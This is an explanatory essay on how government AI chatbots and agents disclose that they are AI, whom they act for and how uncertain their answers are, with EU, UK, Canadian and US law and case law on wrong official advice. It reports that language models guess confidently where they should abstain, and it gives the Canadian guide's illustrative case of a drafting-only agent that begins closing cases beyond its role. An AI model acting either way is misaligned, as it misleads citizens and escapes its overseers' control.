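# How AI agents in public services should disclose their role and uncertainty to citizens

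## What AI agents do in public services and what they could tell citizens

Governments now run services in which software answers citizens' typed questions. The United States opened America.gov in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. Oberoi (2026) reported in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that America.gov gives only information, and that the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. The UK has GOV.UK Chat. Greece has mAigov, which covers more than 1,300 digital services and had answered over 1.6 million queries at the time of the OECD survey *Public services*. An agency that opens such a service has to work out what to tell users about what is replying to them, whom it acts for, what it can decide, how likely it is to be wrong, and when a member of staff will step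 in.

### How the software produces an answer

These services use a large language model. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes such models as statistical models trained on vast amounts of language. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The finished model writes a reply the same way, one word or part of a word at a time, and this process does not check whether the reply is true.

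Public agencies therefore usually add retrieval: finding passages in a set of documents and having the model answer from them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes one such tool in its public record, *GOV.UK Chat*. Software splits about 100,000 government web pages into some 700,000 pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search can then match a question about "money for looking after my mum" to a page on Carer's Allowance, even though they share almost no words. The model receives the best-matching pieces with the question and writes an answer. A further check screens the draft, and the citizen gets the text with links to the source pages.

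If developers also connect the model to tools such as databases, forms and other programs, it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Official definitions differ on whether a system needs this ability to count as an agent. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "AI agents" for systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from New South Wales, Australia, distinguishes agents from chatbots that only generate text. In a wider sense, an AI agent is any system built on a large language model that converses with people or takes steps for them, such as looking up a rule or filing a form. The wider sense suits the subject of disclosure better because a citizen using a chat box cannot see whether it is connected to a filing tool, and the agency may need to tell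 her.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Developers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the patterns in training text. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The researchers asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. For the same reason, a model is probably more likely to be wrong about a benefit rate that changed last April, or an exception that few pages mention, than about a widely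 published rule.

Later stages of training ought to remove such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers train towards for the fact that many survive. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of information or confidence, earns zero. Guessing always pays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on a set of short factual questions:

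| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come first, despite making nearly three times as many errors as the other model. Both models are now outdated, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the same research that *Nature* published in May 2026, still found the problem in leading models.

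Retrieval helps a good deal because the model can take a benefit rate from the right page instead of reproducing it from training. Errors can still arise in two ways. First, the search may return the wrong page, or no page may exist. The Government Digital Service (2026), in *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, concluded from its own trials that giving a partial answer and acknowledging the gap, or giving no answer at all, is better than giving a misleading one. Second, the question may lack facts needed to answer it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes this point about people who go to court without a lawyer. They describe legal matters in everyday words and often start from a mistaken premise, which the model may then accept and build on. The paper presents this as a plausible expectation and does not measure it. The point also applies to benefits, where two people can ask the same question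 and be due different answers.

### Three uses

An enquiry assistant, such as America.gov, GOV.UK Chat or mAigov, answers citizens' questions but makes no decisions about their cases. When it gives a wrong answer, the harm comes from what the citizen does in response.

Other agents carry out transactions. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes two that are already in use. Ukraine's Diia.AI produces income statements and retrieves pension, insurance, property and tax records in a single conversation, and Abu Dhabi's TAMM runs comparable procedures across more than 940 services. An error by such an agent can result in a wrongly filed form or an incorrect record before the citizen has a chance to reconsider. For agents that use their own discretion, Apolitical asks what they can commit the citizen to, what the citizen can reverse, and who is liable when an agent files something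 wrong.

The third use is in casework, the handling of one person's application, claim, complaint or appeal. Some AI tools draft or summarise text for the official handling the case. According to the OECD, France's Albert helps staff at public service centres find regulations and draft replies. The citizen deals with a person and may never learn that software wrote the first draft of the letter. She wouldn't see a notice in a chat window, so the official would have to tell her or include a notice in the letter.

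A system can move from one use to another without anyone deciding that it should. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an illustrative case in which a department sets up an agent only to draft replies, but certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. During a surge of work, the agent starts closing cases, and some clients get incomplete service. The Canadian government wants every agent to display a permission level, such as "draft only", with a short, plain list of what it can and cannot do. It also wants departments to make it obvious whether an agent is suggesting an action or taking it. The government wrote this guidance for public servants, but citizens could use the same list.

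### One question and two replies

Take an invented claimant, Leanne, who is bringing up a seven-year-old and receives Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on a low income or out of work. A school kitchen offers her a part-time job at £600 a month. She opens the benefits department's chat and asks whether the job will affect her benefit. Without any disclosure, the reply might read:

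> Yes. Your payment will go down by 55p for every £1 you earn, so a wage of £600 a month will reduce it by £330. There is no limit on the hours you can work. Your employer will report your wages, so you do not need to do anything.

Nearly all of this matches the general rules on the UK government's page *Universal Credit*, although "most employers" has become "your employer". But the £330 is wrong for Leanne, because someone responsible for a child can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before the payment falls. This exception is on a companion page, *Universal Credit and earnings*. If her wages *W* are more than her allowance *A*, her payment falls by 0.55 × (*W* − *A*), not 0.55 × *W*. Each £100 of allowance is therefore worth £55 a month to her.

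She also never named the benefit. If she had meant Carer's Allowance, which pays £86.45 a week to people who look after someone, the rule would have been that she loses the whole payment once her earnings pass a limit, instead of losing it gradually. Carers UK's *Carer's Allowance and the earnings limit* puts the limit at £204 a week for 2026/27. Working Families' *Carer's Allowance* adds that the limit applies to earnings after tax, National Insurance and allowable expenses, and that uneven earnings can be averaged. A wage of £600 a month is about £138 a week, so the answer would have been that the job does not affect her payment.

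With disclosure, the reply might read:

> You are chatting with an AI system run by the benefits department, not a member of staff. It can explain the published rules, but it cannot see your claim, change your payments or make decisions. Typing here does not count as reporting a change. If you get Universal Credit, the job will probably lower your payment. The general rule is a cut of 55p for each £1 of wages, or £330 a month. The cut is smaller if you are responsible for a child or have a health condition that limits your work, because you can then earn a set amount before it starts. If you get Carer's Allowance, a different rule applies and you may lose nothing. Which benefit do you get, and do you have children? If you would rather have a person check your claim, you can choose "Talk to an adviser". The adviser will see this conversation.

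The opening sentence is identity disclosure, which tells the citizen that she is dealing with AI and not a person. The rest of that paragraph is role disclosure, which tells her whom the AI acts for, what it can do or decide, and what it cannot. If an agency disclosed only identity, Leanne would not know whether she had just reported her new job to the department that pays her. The AI also needs to state whom it acts for because, as Apolitical points out, people also take their government paperwork to ChatGPT, which no public body runs.

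Uncertainty disclosure means telling the citizen how likely an answer is to be wrong or incomplete. The common form is a blanket warning that covers every answer, such as the line in *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) that AI tools can sometimes make mistakes. That warning would be just as true if the £330 figure were correct. The doubt about the £330 is an answer-specific signal, given because this answer is less reliable, and it identifies the fact that would settle the matter. However, the system could not have produced this signal if its search had missed the page about the work allowance.

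When an AI agent offers a citizen an adviser, it is offering a handover, which means passing the conversation or case to a member of staff. According to the OECD, an assistant in the United Arab Emirates can do this in the middle of a conversation. Singapore's government is testing a chatbot that officials have said does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, as CNA reported in *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Whether a handover is worthwhile depends on whether the harm a wrong answer could do outweighs the wait and the staff time.

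The extra detail makes the second reply about three times as long as the first, and Leanne may be reading it on a phone in a queue. An agency cannot disclose everything it knows about its system in every answer, so it has to choose what to include.

### How a benefits office differs from a shop

A shopper who dislikes a shop's chatbot can buy elsewhere, but Leanne has only one benefits department. A shopper misled about a refund usually risks losing the price of the goods, while a misled claimant may lose benefits she lives on, or face a debt or penalty for failing to report something.

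Unlike a shop, the state also owes people reasons for its decisions and a route of appeal. These duties are hard to apply to enquiry assistants. Under "appeals" in its record of GOV.UK Chat, DSIT states only that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That is accurate, but someone who turns down a job or never applies for a benefit because of a wrong reply has no decision to appeal against, and quite possibly does not know that anything went wrong. Even without AI, Apolitical counts eligible households not claiming among the common failures of social protection.

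In its first trial of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they associated the GOV.UK name with credibility and a duty of care (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Later that year, it reported that some users believed answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, while others thought they would spot any mistake themselves (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Meanwhile, the service's terms and conditions make the user "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers (*GOV.UK Chat*, 2025).

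The people who most need an AI agent's answer find it hardest to check. A benefits office has to serve everyone, including people who struggle with a phone, a search box or a page of rules. The OECD lists digital exclusion among the persistent risks of AI in public services, but gives no figures on how such users fare with these tools.

### Fitting trust

Increasing citizens' trust in an assistant is the wrong target for an agency, because it can reduce under-reliance (rejecting a right answer) while increasing over-reliance (acting on a wrong one). Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 86 are right. Citizens who follow all of them act on 14 errors, while those who follow none reject 86 right answers and join the telephone queue. A blanket warning can push people from following every answer towards following none, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are right.

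If the service marks 20 of the 100 answers as doubtful, and 10 of those 20 are wrong, someone who checks the marked answers and follows the other 80 will act on 4 errors instead of 14 and make 20 checks instead of 100 (assuming that a check finds the error). They can safely trust the unmarked answers more, while trusting the marked ones less. The Government Digital Service likewise aims to help users place the "right level of trust" in its products. The Canadian guide warns of both misuse and underuse by public servants, and of staff who, under work pressure, begin to treat an agent's recommendation as the decision.

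Marks of doubt are only useful if they are accurate. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about half of the answers it gives with 50 per cent confidence should be correct. The confidence also has to differ between good answers and bad ones, because an assistant that attached "86 per cent" to each of the 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated but no help to Leanne. A system can meet both requirements without being right about everything. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that cannot use Māori, which can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has the harder job of working out how far to rely on it.

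An agency that judged its assistant by satisfaction scores could easily miss all this, because Leanne might well give a higher score to the first reply, which was short and confidently worded.

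## What the law requires agencies to disclose

If Leanne lived in the European Union, the law would guarantee that she is told the first fact in the longer reply, that she is chatting with an AI system, but very little of the rest. The rule comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system, roughly the body that builds it or has it built under its own name, to design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is AI. Other laws require more, but most of them apply only when software takes part in a decision about someone's case, and Leanne has only asked a question.

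Article 50(1) is only two sentences long, so most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

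### Which systems have to identify themselves

According to the European Commission, the duty applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. The system is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules do not count.
2. Its purpose is to interact with people, so each side can send something and get a response that fits it. One question and one reply are enough.
3. The interaction is direct. It normally happens in real time or close to it, with no human intermediary.
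4. The other party is a human being and not another machine.

An enquiry assistant meets all four, and "public service" comes first in the Commission's list of settings for chatbots. The duty does not apply to an older government chatbot that offers a menu and returns stock answers, because it is not AI in the Act's sense. The duty also does not cover AI search that finds information without generating or modifying content. A department could therefore add a search box to its benefit pages without a notice, but it would need a notice as soon as a language model began writing answers from the search results.

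The Act exempts AI that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Public authorities other than the police can also use this exemption if they have the legal power, and these might include a benefits agency with fraud investigators. If such an agency used the same system for investigations and ordinary enquiries, it would still have to tell people making ordinary enquiries that they were dealing with AI.

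The exemption also does not cover services through which the public can report offences, and most of the Commission's public-sector examples illustrate this limit. They include "AI-enabled police chatbots deployed on official police websites or mobile applications", police telephone hotlines for general inquiries, fraud-reporting portals run by public authorities, and "virtual assistants used for witness statement collection". In several of these, the AI only gathers and sorts information before an official assesses it. The Commission still requires the notice, so an agency is not exempt just because staff make the final decision.

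### What the notice has to convey

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear, distinguishable from its surroundings and accessible to disabled people. It must be given by the first interaction at the latest, or "from the start of the first interaction", as the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, puts it. This means each person's first interaction, and under the guidelines there should be at least one notice at the start of every session. A notice in the terms of use or behind several layers of menus is not enough, because people can easily miss it.

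Public bodies often call their chatbots assistants, but the European Commission does not consider a generic reference to an "assistant" sufficient disclosure on its own. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an inadequate notice. The problem is presumably that a person can be an assistant too. Agencies may still use the word, and the Commission's model sentence for telephone lines is "This is an AI-powered assistant".

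Two other common wordings fail. "Services on this website use AI" leaves unclear whether AI is answering the citizen. "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) refers to a technology that many people have never heard of. *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026), a briefing by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, suggests that a plainly mechanical name such as "Robot Buddy" could be enough without the words "artificial intelligence". Because the briefing adds that this view may not prevail, a benefits office has little reason to rely on such a name alone.

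One prominent notice is usually enough. However, the European Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. These include services for elderly people, disabled people and people with lower literacy, as well as financial advice, legal assistance and complaints handling, so many benefits offices would be covered. On voice lines, the Commission also suggests a reminder when the AI's role changes partway through, for example when a system that has been explaining a form offers to file it. It doesn't say how often reminders should appear, but it warns that people stop seeing them if they appear too often. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.

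### Saying on whose behalf an agent acts

The European Commission's guidelines add a second disclosure for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings, managing correspondence or concluding contracts. These agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is responsible for the consequences.

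In public services this applies both to agencies' agents and to citizens' agents. If a benefits department sent an agent to confirm Leanne's wages with the school kitchen, the agent would have to tell the kitchen manager that it was AI and that it acted for the department. If Leanne's own agent wrote to the department, it would have to tell the official reading the message that it acted for her. An agent should also identify itself again to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when she authorises an action. A reminder makes sense then, because it's her last chance to stop a wrong form from going in.

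This is the closest EU law comes to a general duty of role disclosure, but its legal basis is weak. The AI Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law (2026) noted in an analysis of the draft guidelines. The Commission considered adding rules on agents when it proposed changes to the Act, but decided to address them through interpretation instead. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. A court could accept that this includes telling them who the agent's principal is, or it could hold that the Commission had added a duty that legislators never passed.

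It is also doubtful whether the rule covers a service that only answers questions, because an enquiry assistant doesn't carry out tasks for anyone, at least not the kind in the Commission's examples. If the rule doesn't cover it, Leanne would have to rely on data protection law to learn who runs the chat.

### Why a public agency can hardly ever call its AI "obvious"

No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the system is AI, a standard taken from EU consumer law. Under the European Commission's approach, the provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target group, and then judges whether an average member of that audience would realise it is AI. The provider must be able to demonstrate the result.

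A service open to everyone will almost always fail to qualify for the exception, because its audience includes children, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities. The Commission states that providers cannot rely on the exception where such people may use the system and find its nature less obvious. Widespread awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people who know about chatbots may still not recognise one. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction.

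The exception is more useful inside the agency, because an internal tool does not need an AI notice if its users are trained staff who know that they are using AI. A drafting tool like France's Albert would probably qualify when officials use it. The exception does not settle what citizens should be told when those officials then write to them.

### When a member of staff sends the reply

The duty in Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction with AI, so it does not apply when a citizen writes to an official who uses AI to help compose the answer. Agencies could abuse this by giving an employee nominal oversight of the system and calling every reply a staff reply. The European Commission therefore adds that the "mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" must not be used to avoid the duty. In a service that mixes AI and human messages, the AI messages need a notice unless people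 have properly reviewed them and sent them as the citizen's main contacts. Gleiss Lutz reads this as a test for each message, based on whether a person actually reviewed and sent it.

Suppose the draft reply to Leanne contains the wrong figure of £330. The notice is compulsory if the system sends the reply while a supervisor watches a dashboard and could step in, but not if an adviser reads the draft, checks it against the rules and sends it under her own name. It is less clear whether the notice is compulsory when an adviser approves dozens of drafts an hour, barely reading them, because the guidelines require proper review but do not define it for chat replies.

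The European Commission defines human review for a related duty, and an agency could reasonably borrow that definition. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act obliges a deployer, the body that uses an AI system, to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts "public administration and services" among these matters. A benefits guide written by AI would therefore need a label, unless someone had reviewed it and a person or body held editorial responsibility for it. Review means a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count, so an adviser's hurried check would not qualify. Any substantive AI edit after the sign-off cancels the exemption.

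The legal distinction between AI replies and staff replies assumes that a citizen needs no warning about AI once a competent person has checked the text. That is reasonable if checking catches the errors. The law largely assumes that it does, but evidence from casework is needed to show how well staff review works in practice.

### When the agency counts as the provider

Article 50(1) of the AI Act binds providers but not deployers, so an agency needs to know whether it is a provider, a deployer or both. The Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities that develop a system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use. An agency that pays a contractor to build a chatbot and offers it as "the department's chat" is also a provider.

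If an agency instead buys a chatbot that a company sells under its own brand, and uses it unmodified, the company is the provider and has to build in the notice. The agency becomes the provider if it modifies the chatbot, for instance with new training data, and launches it under its own name. It is less clear whether an agency becomes the provider by connecting a bought chatbot to its own web pages, because the chatbot then retrieves text from those pages but the model itself is unchanged. An agency whose name appears at the top of the chat window would be wise to assume that it is responsible for the notice. An agency that relies on the vendor should at least open the chat and check that the notice appears.

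### How strong the enforcement is

Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. These fines may not apply to a national benefits office, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined. A vendor could therefore face a large fine for an unlabelled chatbot in a country where a ministry that built the same chatbot would face none. The provision appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act that marks the changes of July 2026.

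Chatbots already in use on 2 August 2026 got no grace period for the identity notice. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products under the Act. Some countries were late in setting this up. Gleiss Lutz reported after the duty had begun that Germany's implementing law was still in the legislative process. A complaint may lead to the chatbot being corrected, but someone seeking compensation for acting on a wrong answer has to rely on other law.

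### Duties that begin with a decision

Article 50 does not change data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a body that collects personal data must tell people who it is and what it will use the data for. Article 13 requires it to do this at the time of collection when people provide the data themselves. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere and generally allows up to a month. Article 15 lets people ask for the information later. So if a chat collects Leanne's details, the agency has to identify itself, but it will usually do so in a privacy notice that few people open.

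All three articles require further disclosure when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The agency must tell the person that it makes decisions this way, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 22 allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

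When a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. Public agencies normally rely instead on a law that authorises the decision, and Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. A claimant's right to have a person look at her case may therefore depend on what her national parliament wrote into the benefits statute.

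These rules can still apply when a human signs the decision. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation may itself be an automated decision if the official who receives it nearly always follows it.

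The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 26(11), an agency that deploys such a system must inform people that they are subject to it if it makes decisions or assists in making them. The agency must therefore give this notice even when an official signs the benefit decision, if AI helped to evaluate the claim, although it does not have to give the identity notice when an official reviews a chat reply and sends it.

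Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. People have this right if they believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An enquiry assistant that only explains published rules would probably fall outside all these provisions. One that asked Leanne about her wages and children and then told her whether she qualified would be harder to classify, because this would closely resemble an evaluation of eligibility.

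The notice about high-risk systems was due in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already in use before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

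The right to an explanation in Article 86 already formally exists, because the EU did not postpone the chapter that contains it. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that it does not have to give explanations before December 2027.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

Leanne lives in the UK, where the AI Act does not protect her when she deals with a British department. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has no equivalent of Article 50(1). It does replace Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow software to make significant decisions alone in many more situations than before, but set tighter limits on decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, as decisions about disability benefits often will.

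In exchange, the new articles apply the same safeguards to every significant decision of this kind. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, so an agency should not be able to avoid the safeguards with a token approval. If software alone cut Leanne's Universal Credit, she could insist that a person review the decision. A wrong answer from a chatbot is not a decision, so these articles would not cover it.

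Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making likewise applies to systems that make, or help make, administrative decisions about clients, so it does not cover an assistant that only answers general questions. Departments rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and their duties increase with the level. They must tell clients that automation will play a part, give them a meaningful explanation of the result, and tell them how they can challenge it. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

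### The United States

Federal policy in the US has moved away from notice. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to give timely notice to people who used a service that relied on such AI and were likely to be affected by it. Where AI affected people's rights, agencies also had to tell them when it had contributed to an adverse decision such as a refusal of benefits, provide human consideration and a remedy, and let them choose a human alternative instead where practicable.

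Memo M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. The new memo kept human oversight and, for people affected by "high-impact" AI, access to human review and appeal, but it dropped the individual notices and the opt-out. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects. This description does not easily fit America.gov, which only gives information.

California's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (SB 896, 2024) covers state agencies that use generative AI to "directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". Those messages must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and explain how to contact a human employee. The duty took effect on 1 January 2025, nineteen months before the European one.

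*Cal. Gov. Code § 11549.66* (2024) specifies where the disclaimer goes in each medium. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the start of a letter or email, stay on display throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The EU usually requires only a single notice. It is less clear how SB 896 treats a letter that AI drafted and an official edited and signed, because the agency arguably used a person to communicate.

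The human contact requirement is unusual because it gives people a way to reach a member of staff even when they have only asked a question. It is also modest, since a link to a web page with contact details satisfies it. The section does not require the chatbot to transfer the conversation or the agency to answer within any particular time, so someone who follows the link may have to join a telephone queue and explain everything again.

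### What the rules leave out

The law thus regulates identity disclosure fairly widely, although the firm duties for enquiry assistants come from the EU and California. Rules on uncertainty are much harder to find. Article 50 comes closest in its aims. According to the European Commission, the identity notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be told the system is AI. Like a blanket warning, this does not show them which answers are doubtful.

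In the guidelines, the Commission criticises technical notices that fail to explain "the function or implications of the system for the user". An agency could take this as a reason to state what its chatbot can and cannot do. It would be a stretch to derive a duty to warn about errors from it, because the Commission is explaining why one kind of notice fails.

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act oblige the provider of a high-risk system to declare its level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but those instructions go to the agency, not the citizen, and the figure describes the system as a whole. The GDPR's accuracy principle covers the personal data that an agency holds about Leanne, and a false statement about the work allowance is not data about her. The British, Canadian and American rules on decisions provide for reasons, review or appeal after a decision has been made. California's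 disclaimer covers where a message came from. None of these rules obliges an agency to tell a citizen how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, or even to give a general warning that answers may be wrong.

There is a reasonable case for not legally requiring chatbots to signal uncertainty. An inspector can check in a minute whether a chatbot is labelled as AI, but a signal of doubt is only as good as the measurements behind it, and a legal duty to show one could fill public websites with meaningless confidence scores. This argument is weaker against requiring agencies to measure how often their assistants are wrong, or to publish the results. It also does not explain why the law requires agencies to disclose so little about what their systems cannot do, since an agency knows whether typing a message in its chat window counts as reporting a change of circumstances.

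Access to a person is patchy in a similar way, and outside California it depends almost entirely on there being a decision to review:

| Rule | Who must be told what | When | Must a human be reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone interacting directly with an AI system: that it is AI. Under the guidelines, agents also name their principal | By the first interaction | No |
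| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | People subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions: that it is in use. Those adversely affected by a decision can get an explanation | Notice from 2 December 2027, later for some existing systems; explanation after the decision | No right of contact, though trained staff must oversee the system |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | People whose data the agency uses: who it is and why. For solely automated decisions, also the logic and consequences | At collection, generally within a month if the data come from elsewhere, or on request | For solely automated decisions; where a statute authorises them, its safeguards apply |
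| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions: information about the decision | In connection with the decision | Yes, for those decisions |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Clients: that automation plays a part, and how and why the decision came out as it did | Notice before the decision, explanation after it | A person takes the final decision at the two higher impact levels |
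| US memo M-25-21 | No individual notice | – | Human review and appeal for high-impact AI, where appropriate |
| California SB 896 | People receiving AI-generated messages about services and benefits: that AI produced them, and how to contact an employee | At the start of letters and emails, throughout chats and videos, at the start and end of calls | The message must explain how to reach one |

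## Who bears the loss when an official answer is wrong

The disclosure rules do not specify who bears the loss when a citizen follows a wrong answer. Courts decided similar disputes over bad advice from officials long before chatbots, and the citizen usually lost. The outcome can depend on how firmly the agency stated its advice, so a warning in a chat window may change a user's legal position as well as her expectations.

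### The American rule on public money

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder in San Diego, drew a disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. When he had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked the Navy's personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. A specialist told him he would lose it only if he earned more than 80 per cent of the current pay for his old job two years in a row, and gave him an official form that stated the same rule. But Congress had cut the two years to one in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, went over the limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

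Richmond argued estoppel, the principle that stops someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, money can leave the Treasury only if a statute authorises it, and the statute denied Richmond his pension for those months. The Court reasoned that if a mistaken official could create an entitlement, officials who disliked a limit set by Congress could defeat it by telling people it did not apply. The Court did not decide whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government when no public money is at stake. Suing for damages would not have helped Richmond either, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation.

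Two of the nine justices dissented. Justice Marshall pointed out that Richmond had asked the right questions and that the error was entirely the government's. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but considered the constitutional argument irrelevant, since Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and the dispute was only about the rules for paying it. The majority's rule still governs claims for federal money. A chatbot could easily repeat the Navy's mistake if even one outdated page remained among the documents it searches.

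### The British rule on unqualified statements

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, British courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it told someone. The usual test comes from a 1989 tax case, *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents Ltd*. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as quoted in the case summary *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*.

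The tax authority, HMRC, has turned the doctrine into a checklist for its staff. According to HMRC's *ADML1300*, a page of its internal manual, wrong advice binds the department only if all of these hold:

1. The customer made it plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and what she would use it for.
2. She gave all the relevant information.
3. The advice was clear and carried no qualification.
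4. She acted on it.
5. She would be worse off if HMRC now applied the correct rule.
6. Applying the correct rule would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

Even a customer who passes all six tests keeps the benefit of the mistake only for the past. HMRC's *ADML2000* tells staff to correct the tax position as soon as possible.

Benefit claimants can use the doctrine too. Spicker explains in *Discretion in overpayment recovery* that claimants once had to repay an overpayment only if they had misstated or withheld a material fact. In 2013, however, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gained a general power to recover overpayments, which it routinely uses even when the mistake was its own. One claimant, K, received Universal Credit for her 17-year-old son, who was doing an apprenticeship. She repeatedly asked the DWP whether this was right, and staff reassured her, according to Williams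 in *Overpayments*. The DWP later decided to recover the money, but the High Court overturned its decisions in February 2023, as her lawyers report in Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023).

Few claimants will find it easy to repeat K's success. CPAG's *Overpayments and 'legitimate expectation'* notes that the defence fails if the claimant left out or misstated a fact, because the official's assurance was then based on incomplete or wrong information. An ordinary benefits tribunal also cannot apply the defence. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that claimants can appeal only the amount of such a debt, and that K's case does not let a tribunal cancel it. The claimant has to go to the High Court for judicial review. Deane, of the trust and estate practitioners' body STEP, calls that route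 "uncertain and expensive" for taxpayers, and it must be at least as daunting for someone on Universal Credit.

### How a caveat can remove protection

The first of the two replies to Leanne said that her employer would report her wages, "so you do not need to do anything". If the school kitchen reported nothing for four months and the DWP overpaid her, she could argue, as K did, that the department had reassured her. Her case would be weaker than K's because she asked one general question and never named her benefit.

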